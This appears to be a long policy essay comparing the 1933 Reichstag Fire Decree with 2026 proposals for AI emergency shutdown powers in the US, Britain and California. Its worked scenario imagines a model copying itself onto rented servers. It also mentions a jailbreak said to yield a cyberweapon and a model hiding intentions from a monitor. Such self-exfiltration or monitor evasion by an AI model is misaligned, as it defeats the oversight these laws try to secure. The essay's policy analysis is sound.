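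Mommsen thought the main break with the Berlin decree was that the government, not the president, decided when to use § 2. Raithel and Strenge think the change went further, because the Berlin decree had contained no such power. They also note that § 2 let the cabinet force a state into line, which Article 48 had reserved to the president. The clause's opening "if" helped to disguise this. Frick assured the Bavarian envoy that the decree was meant to avoid appointing commissioners, and the *Frankfurter Zeitung* took § 2 as essentially a warning to the states.

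The decree created no special courts, which also had a calming effect. The same newspaper saw this as a sign that independent judges would still check the police. On 21 March the government set up special courts after all, using an emergency decree of October 1931 that was still in force.

### The law that nobody passed

When protections have to be copied into each new decree, whoever drafts it can leave them out. The statute that was meant to supply the details of Article 48 would have been more reliable, because it could have fixed the conditions of an emergency, the permitted measures and the rights of detainees for every decree.

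In 1923 Hugo Preuß, who drafted the constitution, wrote that such a law would restrict the president's emergency powers and might be desirable in quieter times. For the present, he thought, the republic had to keep its freedom of action as wide as possible. *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* (Endo, 2024) follows his debate with the constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt.

Schmitt wrote in 1921 that it made little sense to let the president use poison gas on cities and then grant him separate permission to allow newspaper bans. In 1924 he argued that the list of seven rights limited only what the president could formally suspend, not what he could disregard in a particular case. He thought the constitution's framers had accepted so broad a power mainly because they expected the implementing law soon.

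In June 1919 the government told the interior ministry to draft a law on Article 48, but it is unclear why that attempt failed. The model decree, approved that summer as a stopgap, took the law's place. By 1924 a senior Berlin judge was writing about "the missing law on Article 48". Archivportal-D's *Artikel 48 der Reichsverfassung*, an inventory of the chancellery's files, lists his essay and a November 1926 letter on the subject from Hindenburg to the chancellor, Wilhelm Marx. Hindenburg resisted any legal limit on his emergency powers.

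The quieter times Preuß had waited for came. Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg as Reich President*, recalls that Hindenburg did not use Article 48 in his first five years. With no emergency under way, a limit would have hindered the government little, but there was also little pressure to pass one. According to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, the Reichstag adopted the interior ministry's budget for 1930 and, with it, a committee resolution on enacting the law, but no law followed.

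### Who could still have cancelled the decree

Preuß held that a court could enforce the president's duty to cancel an emergency measure if the Reichstag demanded it. But no Reichstag was sitting on 28 February 1933.

Brecht named this as another difference from Ebert's time. He wrote that emergency decrees had always been subject to an existing Reichstag then. He was mostly right, although the Reichstag adjourned for more than two months during the emergency of 1923 and 1924, which made it harder to demand repeal. Under Hindenburg, the Reichstag had already been dissolved for over a month when the Berlin decree appeared in July 1932.

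The gap in 1933 was short because the election was only five days away. The Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote, and with their conservative partners they held 340 of the 647 seats. The 81 Communist deputies were not free to attend, but even with them, a motion to cancel the decree would have needed votes from the governing parties.

The courts were little more of a check on the decrees. An article in the journal JUSTICE explains that the Leipzig constitutional court had no full power of review, so no body could judge whether the president's decrees were constitutional. Ordinary courts could consider a decree when a case required it, but they were slow. The Supreme Court ruled on the validity of the September 1923 decree in January 1925, almost a year after that emergency had ended.

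### What the government did with it

In the first weeks the decree served mainly as a legal basis for arresting Communists, Social Democrats and anyone the police associated with them, and for banning publications. Under § 1, the police could hold people without a specific charge and without bringing them before a judge the next day. Press bans became easier because publishers lost the right of appeal they had kept under the decree of 4 February.

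Section 4 punished disobedience to any order made under the decree with at least a month in prison or a fine of 150 to 15,000 marks, and with the death penalty if the disobedience caused a death. The clause came largely from earlier decrees. The legal historian Gerhard Werle judged that, combined with an open-ended suspension of rights, it gave the authorities practically unlimited power to issue orders and punish people for ignoring them.

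The other purpose was to take over the states. SA men pressured the remaining independent governments on the streets, while Frick, in Berlin, used or threatened to use § 2 against them. Within weeks these governments had resigned or been removed. They were replaced first by commissioners of the kind Frick had told the Bavarians were not planned, and then by Nazi ministries.

It is hard to tell how much the decree influenced the election of 5 March. It crippled the opposition's campaign, and it may have frightened some people out of voting for the Nazis. It would also have given Hitler a basis for a coup if he had lost, although no source shows that anyone drafted it for that purpose.

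The decree's written limits soon stopped mattering. Officials interpreted "Communist acts of violence" so broadly that they used the decree against church groups and opponents of vaccination. The Gestapo relied on it for years, but by 1940 the security police preferred to cite a general mission to rebuild the National Socialist state. Although the government repealed some of the decree's death penalties in 1935, the suspension of rights lasted until 1945.

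### How the Enabling Act differed

The political scientist Ernst Fraenkel called the decree the "constitutional charter" of the Third Reich. Raithel and Strenge object that this widely used phrase plays down the Enabling Act, which the Reichstag passed on 23 March 1933. The decree freed the police from having to respect basic rights and let the government override the states, but it did not let the cabinet make laws. Hitler still needed the Reichstag or Hindenburg's signature for that.

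The Enabling Act removed this dependence by allowing the cabinet to pass laws, including laws that departed from the constitution, without the approval of the Reichstag or the president. From then on the Reichstag's right to demand the repeal of the Fire Decree was worthless, because the cabinet could have enacted the same rules itself.

The decree helped produce the two-thirds majority that the Enabling Act needed. None of the Communist deputies could take their seats, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were in prison, in hiding or abroad. The 94 who attended all voted against the Act, but every other party voted for it, and it passed by 444 votes to 94.

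The Nazis had prepared for the Enabling Act in a way they had not for the decree. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, shows from the cabinet records how deliberately Hitler pursued it. The phrase "distress of people and Reich" in its official title came from an earlier enabling act of December 1923. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, notes that the government before Hitler's had also meant to ask the Reichstag for an enabling act, to fight unemployment.

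Unlike the decree, the Enabling Act had a sunset clause. It was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's. The Reichstag, which by then had no opposition, renewed it before that date.

### What a template carries over

The older texts saved drafting time and made the new decree look ordinary. Newspapers compared it with the emergency of 1923, which the republic had survived, and none of those that Raithel and Strenge examined mentioned that it omitted the detention law or had no end date.

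The pattern could do harm even though it was familiar, but it was not tied to Hitler. Raithel and Strenge suggest that the war-game draft of November 1932, which proposed military rule on much the same lines, might have offered a last chance to keep him out of power.

Earlier decrees had stated that the death penalty applied only to acts committed after publication. Frick's text left this out of its clause on heavier penalties (the last row of the table), perhaps already with van der Lubbe in mind. The omission alone made no difference, because the rule against retroactive punishment belonged to ordinary law and applied whether or not a decree repeated it. The cabinet therefore had to wait for the Enabling Act to get round it.

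The right to see a judge by the day after arrest came from a 1916 wartime law, which after the war applied in an emergency only if the decree invoked it. The 1933 decree did not, and so removed the hearing, the lawyer, the appeal and the three-month limit. In 1923 the Reichstag was sitting and had pressed the government to restore these protections. In 1933 the deputies who would have done so were in prison, in exile or in the minority.

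## The case for enacting AI emergency powers before an incident

The officials who wrote the Reichstag Fire Decree could leave out the old protections for prisoners because the Reichstag had never passed a law requiring them in every emergency. Supporters of AI emergency powers want legislatures to pass such a law for AI now, while there is time to debate it.

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to keep a working way to stop their models and let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it. In Britain, Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru with one independent, proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human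 extinction from superintelligent AI, publishes the text of the British amendment and has endorsed the American bill.

Two more calls came on 18 November. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. "California isn't waiting until it is too late," he said in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

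### Harm may spread faster than a legislature can act

Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* (2026) took its headline from a bipartisan push for AI regulation that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, led in September. The urgency comes from what AI systems have begun to do. Rep. Ted Lieu argues that they no longer just answer questions but take actions, such as making financial transactions or running transport systems. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced technology, warned that frontier models would soon be able to run offensive cyber operations "at machine speed". Such an attack could cross a country's networks in hours, while a bill normally takes months to pass.

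The Kill Switch Act is an example of the normal pace of legislation. Two weeks after introducing it, Lieu said Congress had to pass it this year. More than four months later, it was one of many AI bills still in committee, and members were already discussing what the next Congress would do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The next Congress convenes in January, and any bill this one has not passed by then will lapse.

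A legislature's usual pace is a poor guide to its pace after a disaster. The German government issued its emergency decree less than a day after the Reichstag fire, but Hitler's ministers did not need a vote because they could rely on Article 48. The German example therefore gives some support to the case for enacting powers in advance, since officials can write a text overnight if they already have the legal power to issue it.

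### What governments can order today

Lawyers and officials disagree more about whether governments already have enough power than about speed. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, thinks they do not. Whittaker's summary of its report says present safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency* reports that the think tank wants officials to be able to compel companies to share information, and to restrict public access to their models, in an emergency.

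The Commons committee came to a similar view fourteen months later. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests new models with the developers' consent but is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this arrangement does not guarantee that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts "when public and company safety assessments differ". Emergency powers would matter most then, because a developer that agrees its model is dangerous can switch it off without an order. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, was blunter when he opened the inquiry in October. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," he said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

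In Britain, ministers could presumably use the Civil Contingencies Act to make a regulation that orders a data centre to close. But they would have to write the regulation during the incident, with no agreed list of what it may contain, under a part of the Act that no government has ever used.

The American sponsors have a more concrete example from earlier in 2026, when the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu and Moran complained that it had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". A press account on Lieu's website describes the step more mildly, as a restriction on access under export-control powers. Either way, the episode supports both sides, because the government found a law it could use at short notice, but that law was about what Americans may sell abroad, and its conditions had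 little to do with whether a model was dangerous to people at home. Lieu wants a law that gives the government "clear authority and process" for such cases.

### The equipment has to exist first

An order to stop a model achieves nothing if the person who receives it cannot carry it out. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, noted in support of the American bill that no law guarantees that the leading companies can shut down their systems.

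The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop inference (the running of a model to produce output), end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. A sudden shutdown may do more harm than the fault that prompted it, for example at a hospital that uses the model to sort emergency patients, and the bill would require the Secretary to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

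Under the British amendment, ministers' regulations would have to make data centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's direction, and hold regular emergency exercises. The secure channel is needed because, if an attacker is already inside the network, an operator has no good reason to believe that a shutdown order sent by ordinary email came from a minister.

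California's recommendations would require developers to have "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to design legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Governor Newsom had asked the experts how companies and the state could ensure that someone can stop a dangerous model before it does more harm.

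Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a consultancy-style guide for company risk officers, calls an order that nobody can execute "a paper control". It advises companies to record how to disable each important system, who may do it, how long it takes, and what else stops working.

Past emergencies support this part of the argument best. Mason writes that Britain's planners in 1939 could not have designed or used the War Book without existing emergency powers and a continuous series of earlier War Books going back to 1911. In Berlin in 1933, Göring's police already had arrest lists, a radio network and officers on duty, so they could enforce the decree as soon as it was written and signed. A government that wanted to halt an AI model would need equipment and practised staff at companies it does not run.

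The Kill Switch Act gives officials up to 90 days after enactment to write the rule on shutdown capability, and up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. If Congress passed it the day after an incident, a developer without shutdown capability might still lack it three months later. Most large developers can presumably already turn off the service they sell. Stopping a copy of a model that runs on somebody else's machines is much harder, and no standard procedure for that exists.

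The American bill gives a developer fifteen days to report a covered incident, which is far too long if the government is supposed to respond on the first night. California's current law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also allows fifteen days for most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Safeguards that take time to write

Supporters also argue that a law debated in calm can contain protections that a law written overnight will lack. Steinhauser praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Mason has made the fullest case, though about war rather than AI. He wants Britain's planned Defence Readiness Bill to contain new emergency powers. The University of Exeter quotes his view that "maximum clarity and transparency at the design stage" will be crucial if the public is to accept them. He thinks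 this holds even for powers no government ever uses.

The Weimar record partly supports him. Frick's officials, working overnight, drafted a decree that left out the judge's hearing and the appeal provided by the 1916 detention law. But the Reichstag had passed that law in the middle of a world war. The presence of critics in a sitting parliament mattered more than calm, and the republic passed no law on Article 48 even in its quiet years.

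A published bill also lets critics look for its faults. Frazier objected in print to unclear shutdown powers while Congress could still change the wording. In 1933 the ministers had one day to consider the decree, and they focused mostly on a single clause.

Whether AI bills written before a disaster actually contain better safeguards is something their texts can show.

### The American and British texts compared

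This comparison follows the wording of the bill Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress and the amendment the UK Parliament published.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | "Last-resort powers" amendment (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State, once regulations have granted the power |
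| Who or what the order covers | A company that offers a costly model to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it | A data centre, or an AI system that one makes available |
| Trigger | The Secretary "determines" that a covered incident "has occurred" | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI-related compromise of important systems poses a catastrophic risk |
| Measures | Any proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Shutdown |
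| Duration | No limit | No limit; a data centre must complete a post-mortem before reopening |
| Report to the legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | High Court, but only for enforcement action |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, $2 million a day for other breaches | A criminal offence for breaching the duties to prepare; no sentence stated |

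The American bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. This threshold and the $500 million revenue test would exempt small companies and academic users, but also a dangerous model from a developer that earns little, including one that gives its model away. The Secretary must revise both definitions every year by regulation, so the official who uses the power would also have some control over how many companies it covers.

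Supporters have described the trigger more broadly than the bill defines it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill lets the Secretary issue an order only after finding that an incident has happened, and it uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage about what equipment the Secretary should consider requiring. Lieu and Moran also presented the bill as an answer to the Anthropic case, in which officials worried about what the models could do, but a dangerous ability is a covered incident only if the model conceals it or acts on it.

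Yet the bill defines an incident so loosely that the trigger may be easy to meet. A "loss-of-control scenario" requires only that the system pursue an unintended goal, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, this would cover a shopping assistant that kept ordering goods its operator had not asked for, if it ran on an expensive enough model, though the Secretary would still have to choose a proportionate response. It is also unclear whether the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" would cover a case like the OpenAI incident that preceded the bill, which began inside a test and continued outside it.

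The British trigger requires a greater danger, a catastrophic risk, but less proof. Its vague terms are mostly matters of degree, such as "large-scale" disruption and a "reasonable likelihood" of it. A bigger uncertainty is that the amendment would not create the power directly, because it provides only that regulations "may" confer last-resort powers on the minister. If Parliament passed the amendment and no minister made the regulations, the government would gain no new power.

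Neither text limits how long an order lasts. The German model decree of 1919 used the words "until further notice", and the 2026 text gives no duration, which has much the same effect. British ministers do have a strict model in the Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

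### One incident under both laws

In the earlier example, hospitals lose their records at ten on a Monday night, and by four in the morning engineers suspect that a well-known American model has copied itself onto rented servers and is spreading from there. Suppose that both countries have enacted their proposals, that British ministers have made the necessary regulations, and that the servers are in a data centre in whichever country is responding.

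In Washington, the Homeland Security Secretary decides, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, and then determine that a covered incident has occurred. Nobody can yet show ten deaths or $100 million of damage, so the natural ground is loss of control, which includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill sets no standard of proof, so it is unclear whether a strong suspicion at four in the morning is enough.

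If the Secretary signs the order, it goes to the developer. The developer must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The agency then checks compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

The developer has until four on Thursday morning to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is refused. A developer that files just before the deadline may therefore wait until the following Tuesday for a decision. It can also challenge the order in the appeals court within 60 days of the order, and that court could presumably suspend it under its general powers. Hospitals and businesses that rely on the model receive a notice but have no right of their own to object.

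The order might also fail to reach the suspected copy, because it binds the developer, who does not control the machines the copy is running on. The bill contains no clear power to direct the company that rents out the servers, unless that company is itself a covered entity.

In London the Secretary of State can send a direction straight to the data centre. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that important network and information systems are compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. The hospital failures easily meet the first condition and probably the third. If the engineers' evidence supports the second, the minister can send the direction through the secure channel at four in the morning without having to consult anyone.

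By the following Tuesday the minister must give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses as soon as practicable. The amendment does not provide for a vote, so the debate could embarrass the minister but not by itself end the shutdown.

The operator has a limited right to object. The High Court can confirm, change or cancel a measure and order compensation, but only when officials suspect an offence and intervene, for example by entering the premises to turn off systems. To challenge the original direction, the operator would have to use ordinary judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions. The offence covers breaches of the duties to install equipment, keep channels open and hold exercises. The amendment does not expressly make it a crime to ignore a shutdown direction, though the regulations could do so.

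The definition of the systems it covers creates a further problem. An AI system counts only if a data centre makes it available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The original model plainly meets that test, but a runaway copy that serves no customers may not, unless a court treats the two as one system. The drafters seem to have had a commercial service in mind, so the wording is poorly suited to the kind of escape that most worries their supporters.

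If the servers were abroad, the minister would probably have no power over them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A power over British data centres gives ministers some control over foreign models, but only while those models run in Britain.

Ending the shutdown would be difficult in both countries. If the American developer repairs the fault on day 70, the deadlines for asking the Secretary to reconsider (day 2) and for going to court (day 60) have already passed, and the bill sets out no later procedure for lifting the order. In Britain the data centre may reopen after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another, but the amendment does not say who judges whether those steps are good enough, leaving that to the regulations. Meanwhile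 every other customer of that data centre is offline, possibly including some of the hospitals.

### Proposals to block models before harm

Three broader federal proposals for permanent regulation would let the US government stop dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the publication Transformer. None had become law by 4 December.

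The oldest is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* describes the July version as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. According to the Bureau of AI, the revised text would add an Office of AI Security, wider incident reporting and civil penalties connected with near misses. It would set no binding federal safety standards.

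Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is a licence rather than an emergency power, because it would always apply and would require the company to show that its model is safe. It would avoid the question of when an emergency has begun, at least for unreleased models. Dealing with a model that escaped during development would still require a different law.

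Beyer, the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the text was still a discussion draft in December. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI objects that the published summaries do not explain what evidence would meet that standard, and makes the same complaint about California's use of "emergency". Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so Congress would have to pass it well before an incident for them to be in effect.

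California may move first. Its recommendations, which also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement (an AI model designing its own successor without human input), have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue legislation quickly once he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The announcement does not name the official who would order a shutdown or explain how a company could challenge it, so the legislature will have to settle both.

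In Britain, the Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June. The government rejected an AI kill switch in September, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that month that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's report in November again raised the lack of a power to halt deployment with ministers, who by convention have two months to reply.

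## The case against enacting them in advance

The British ministers who rejected an AI kill switch in September doubted that it would work. Most other critics worry that officials would use it too readily. In the US Senate that same month, Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy. According to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which takes Paul's side, Paul cited the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better first.

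### Emergency powers before the emergency

Kevin Frazier, who finds the shutdown proposals dangerously unclear, also has a broader objection. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that growing fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

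Officials can usually invoke an emergency power only after an event, such as a flood or an invasion. An AI catastrophe has not happened, but nobody can rule one out, so an official who treats the fear of one as reason enough can act at any time. After a few such uses, the exceptional procedure becomes the ordinary one, and the slower procedure, with its hearings and published reasons, falls out of use.

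There is plenty of fear to draw on. In Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen cite a poll taken after the summer's "rogue" AI incidents. Six in ten American adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin think many American emergency powers have already become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

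But Frazier warns against using powers early, and a legislature can enact a power without allowing its early use. The unused part of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act shows that a standing power need not become routine. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to find that an incident has already occurred, although the bill's loose definition of an incident weakens that condition. The warning applies better to the draft SAFE AI Act, because a "serious and immediate danger" can exist before anything has gone wrong.

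Frazier also distrusts laws written while the public is alarmed. *Beware of panic policies* (Frazier, 2026) gives the example of a 2001 proposal by American paediatricians that every infant should have a separate seat on a plane. The aviation regulator went on letting parents hold small children on their laps, reasoning that the price of another ticket would push some families onto the roads, where the child would be in far more danger. An order to shut down an AI model could do similar hidden harm if the people who relied on it turned to something worse.

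This argument also counts against waiting. If Congress passes nothing now, the pressure to legislate will peak in the days after a disaster, which is when Frazier trusts legislators least. Officials would then have a few hours and an old text to copy, as Frick's ministry did on the night of the fire. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht observes that late or reactive laws have often given the executive more power, citing the Patriot Act of 2001. He would rather have an imperfect law soon than a better one after the next Congress has settled in.

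The two sides also disagree about whether 2026 is a calm year. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act describe it as a law made before the crisis. A legislator who thinks the panic has already started might prefer to wait until it subsides, but there may be no calm period between this summer's incidents and a worse one.

### A switch in one country

Britain's Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the proposal on 11 September. It said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC, in a report that Slashdot quotes, that blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Parliament could still pass the proposal, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely.

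Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the government for a bleaker reason. He told the BBC that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. His remark became the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

The objection holds for one use of the power. If a group abroad attacks Britain with a model running on foreign servers, cutting off British customers does not affect the attackers. A domestic order can do more when the system runs in a British data centre, or when the danger comes from a British hospital's own use of a faulty model. Alex Sobel's amendment is about systems in data centres, so it covers at least some of the cases where a British minister could make a difference.

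The government's own plans also depend on domestic protection against foreign threats. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on 30 November for international agreement on four "guardrails", the first of which is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel wants to amend. The bill brings data centres under tougher security rules and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Ministers think it worth passing even though foreign attackers will not obey it either. Burnham's announcement did not include a shutdown power.

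The Cabinet Office's reasoning has less force in the United States, where many of the leading developers are. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in Lawfare, start from a similar premise, that Washington cannot stop frontier AI from spreading by controlling exports. They conclude that it should regulate AI better at home, which they think it can do without stifling competition.

A compulsory switch might also be dangerous in itself. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. An attacker capable of that, human or not, might also take over the shutdown channel and turn off every service that depends on a model. The risk depends on the design. Under the British amendment, the minister sends a direction and the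 data centre's staff carry it out, which is safer than letting a ministry shut down the data centre remotely.

### The US government and Anthropic

Other critics fear that control over AI models would give officials control over speech, research and competition. In 2026 the US government twice used national-security powers against one developer, Anthropic, without any law written for AI emergencies.

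The first use grew out of a contract dispute in which Anthropic opposed the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

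Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. Free-speech groups and the Cato Institute supported it in FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record the government produced to justify its actions "slim". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them.

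The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on a parallel designation. In April it declined to suspend the measure while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's models could be unreliable in military operations because of their built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United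 States Department of War*).

The supply chain law is a permanent security power that can be used without an emergency, so the case is only a partial precedent. But the judges in April gave the government more leeway because of the war, and a court asked to suspend an AI shutdown order during a cyberattack might well reason the same way.

The second use was the export-control order that Lieu and Moran complained about. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The models had been on sale for three days (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*).

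The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable past its safeguards, that could make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government took no action against those models, and the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* treats this inconsistency as evidence against the national-security explanation. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

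The order's legal basis was also shaky. Export law had not traditionally covered remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on several theories that might justify the order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out compulsory licensing. The article calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

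None of this proves that the order was a pretext. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if the response was disproportionate, and rejects the idea that Washington was targeting Europe. Still, CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that the order hurt the people who defend computer networks, and that the government lifted it after several weeks. Rozenshtein adds that keeping foreign staff away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair it.

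Officials who can switch a model off may be able to influence its developer without using that power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that before the June order, the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the release. It concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Leicht describes companies giving way in advance because they fear something worse, and notes that officials also got OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models. A developer in that position has reason to hesitate before criticising the government or publishing research that embarrasses it.

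Critics can fairly conclude from this that the same people would hold any new power. Rozenshtein and Maldonado argue that Congress should define the power, because officials have shown they will act without a definition. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* similarly criticises the lack of a plan. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing of models. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous ones, with protection against political favouritism.

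A new statute would help only if it also closed the existing legal routes. Otherwise, a Secretary who could not meet the conditions of the Kill Switch Act might go back to export control. Congress has considered closing at least one such route. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence spending bill contained wording that would stop the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

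### An incident to fit the law

If a law specifies in advance which incident triggers a power, anyone who wants that power used knows which incident to produce. An unscrupulous government could provoke such an incident, exaggerate one, or classify an ordinary failure as one. Under the Kill Switch Act, a single model hiding an intention from a monitoring system outside structured testing would be enough to trigger the power. Somebody with access to the model could presumably cause this with carefully chosen instructions.

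A rival firm could exploit the trigger too. The report that led to the June order came from outside Anthropic, reportedly from Amazon, which invests in the company and supplies it with computing power. There is no sign that Amazon acted in bad faith, and as an investor it had something to lose. But Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable for weeks while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so competitors have seen that one report to the government can keep a rival's products off the market.

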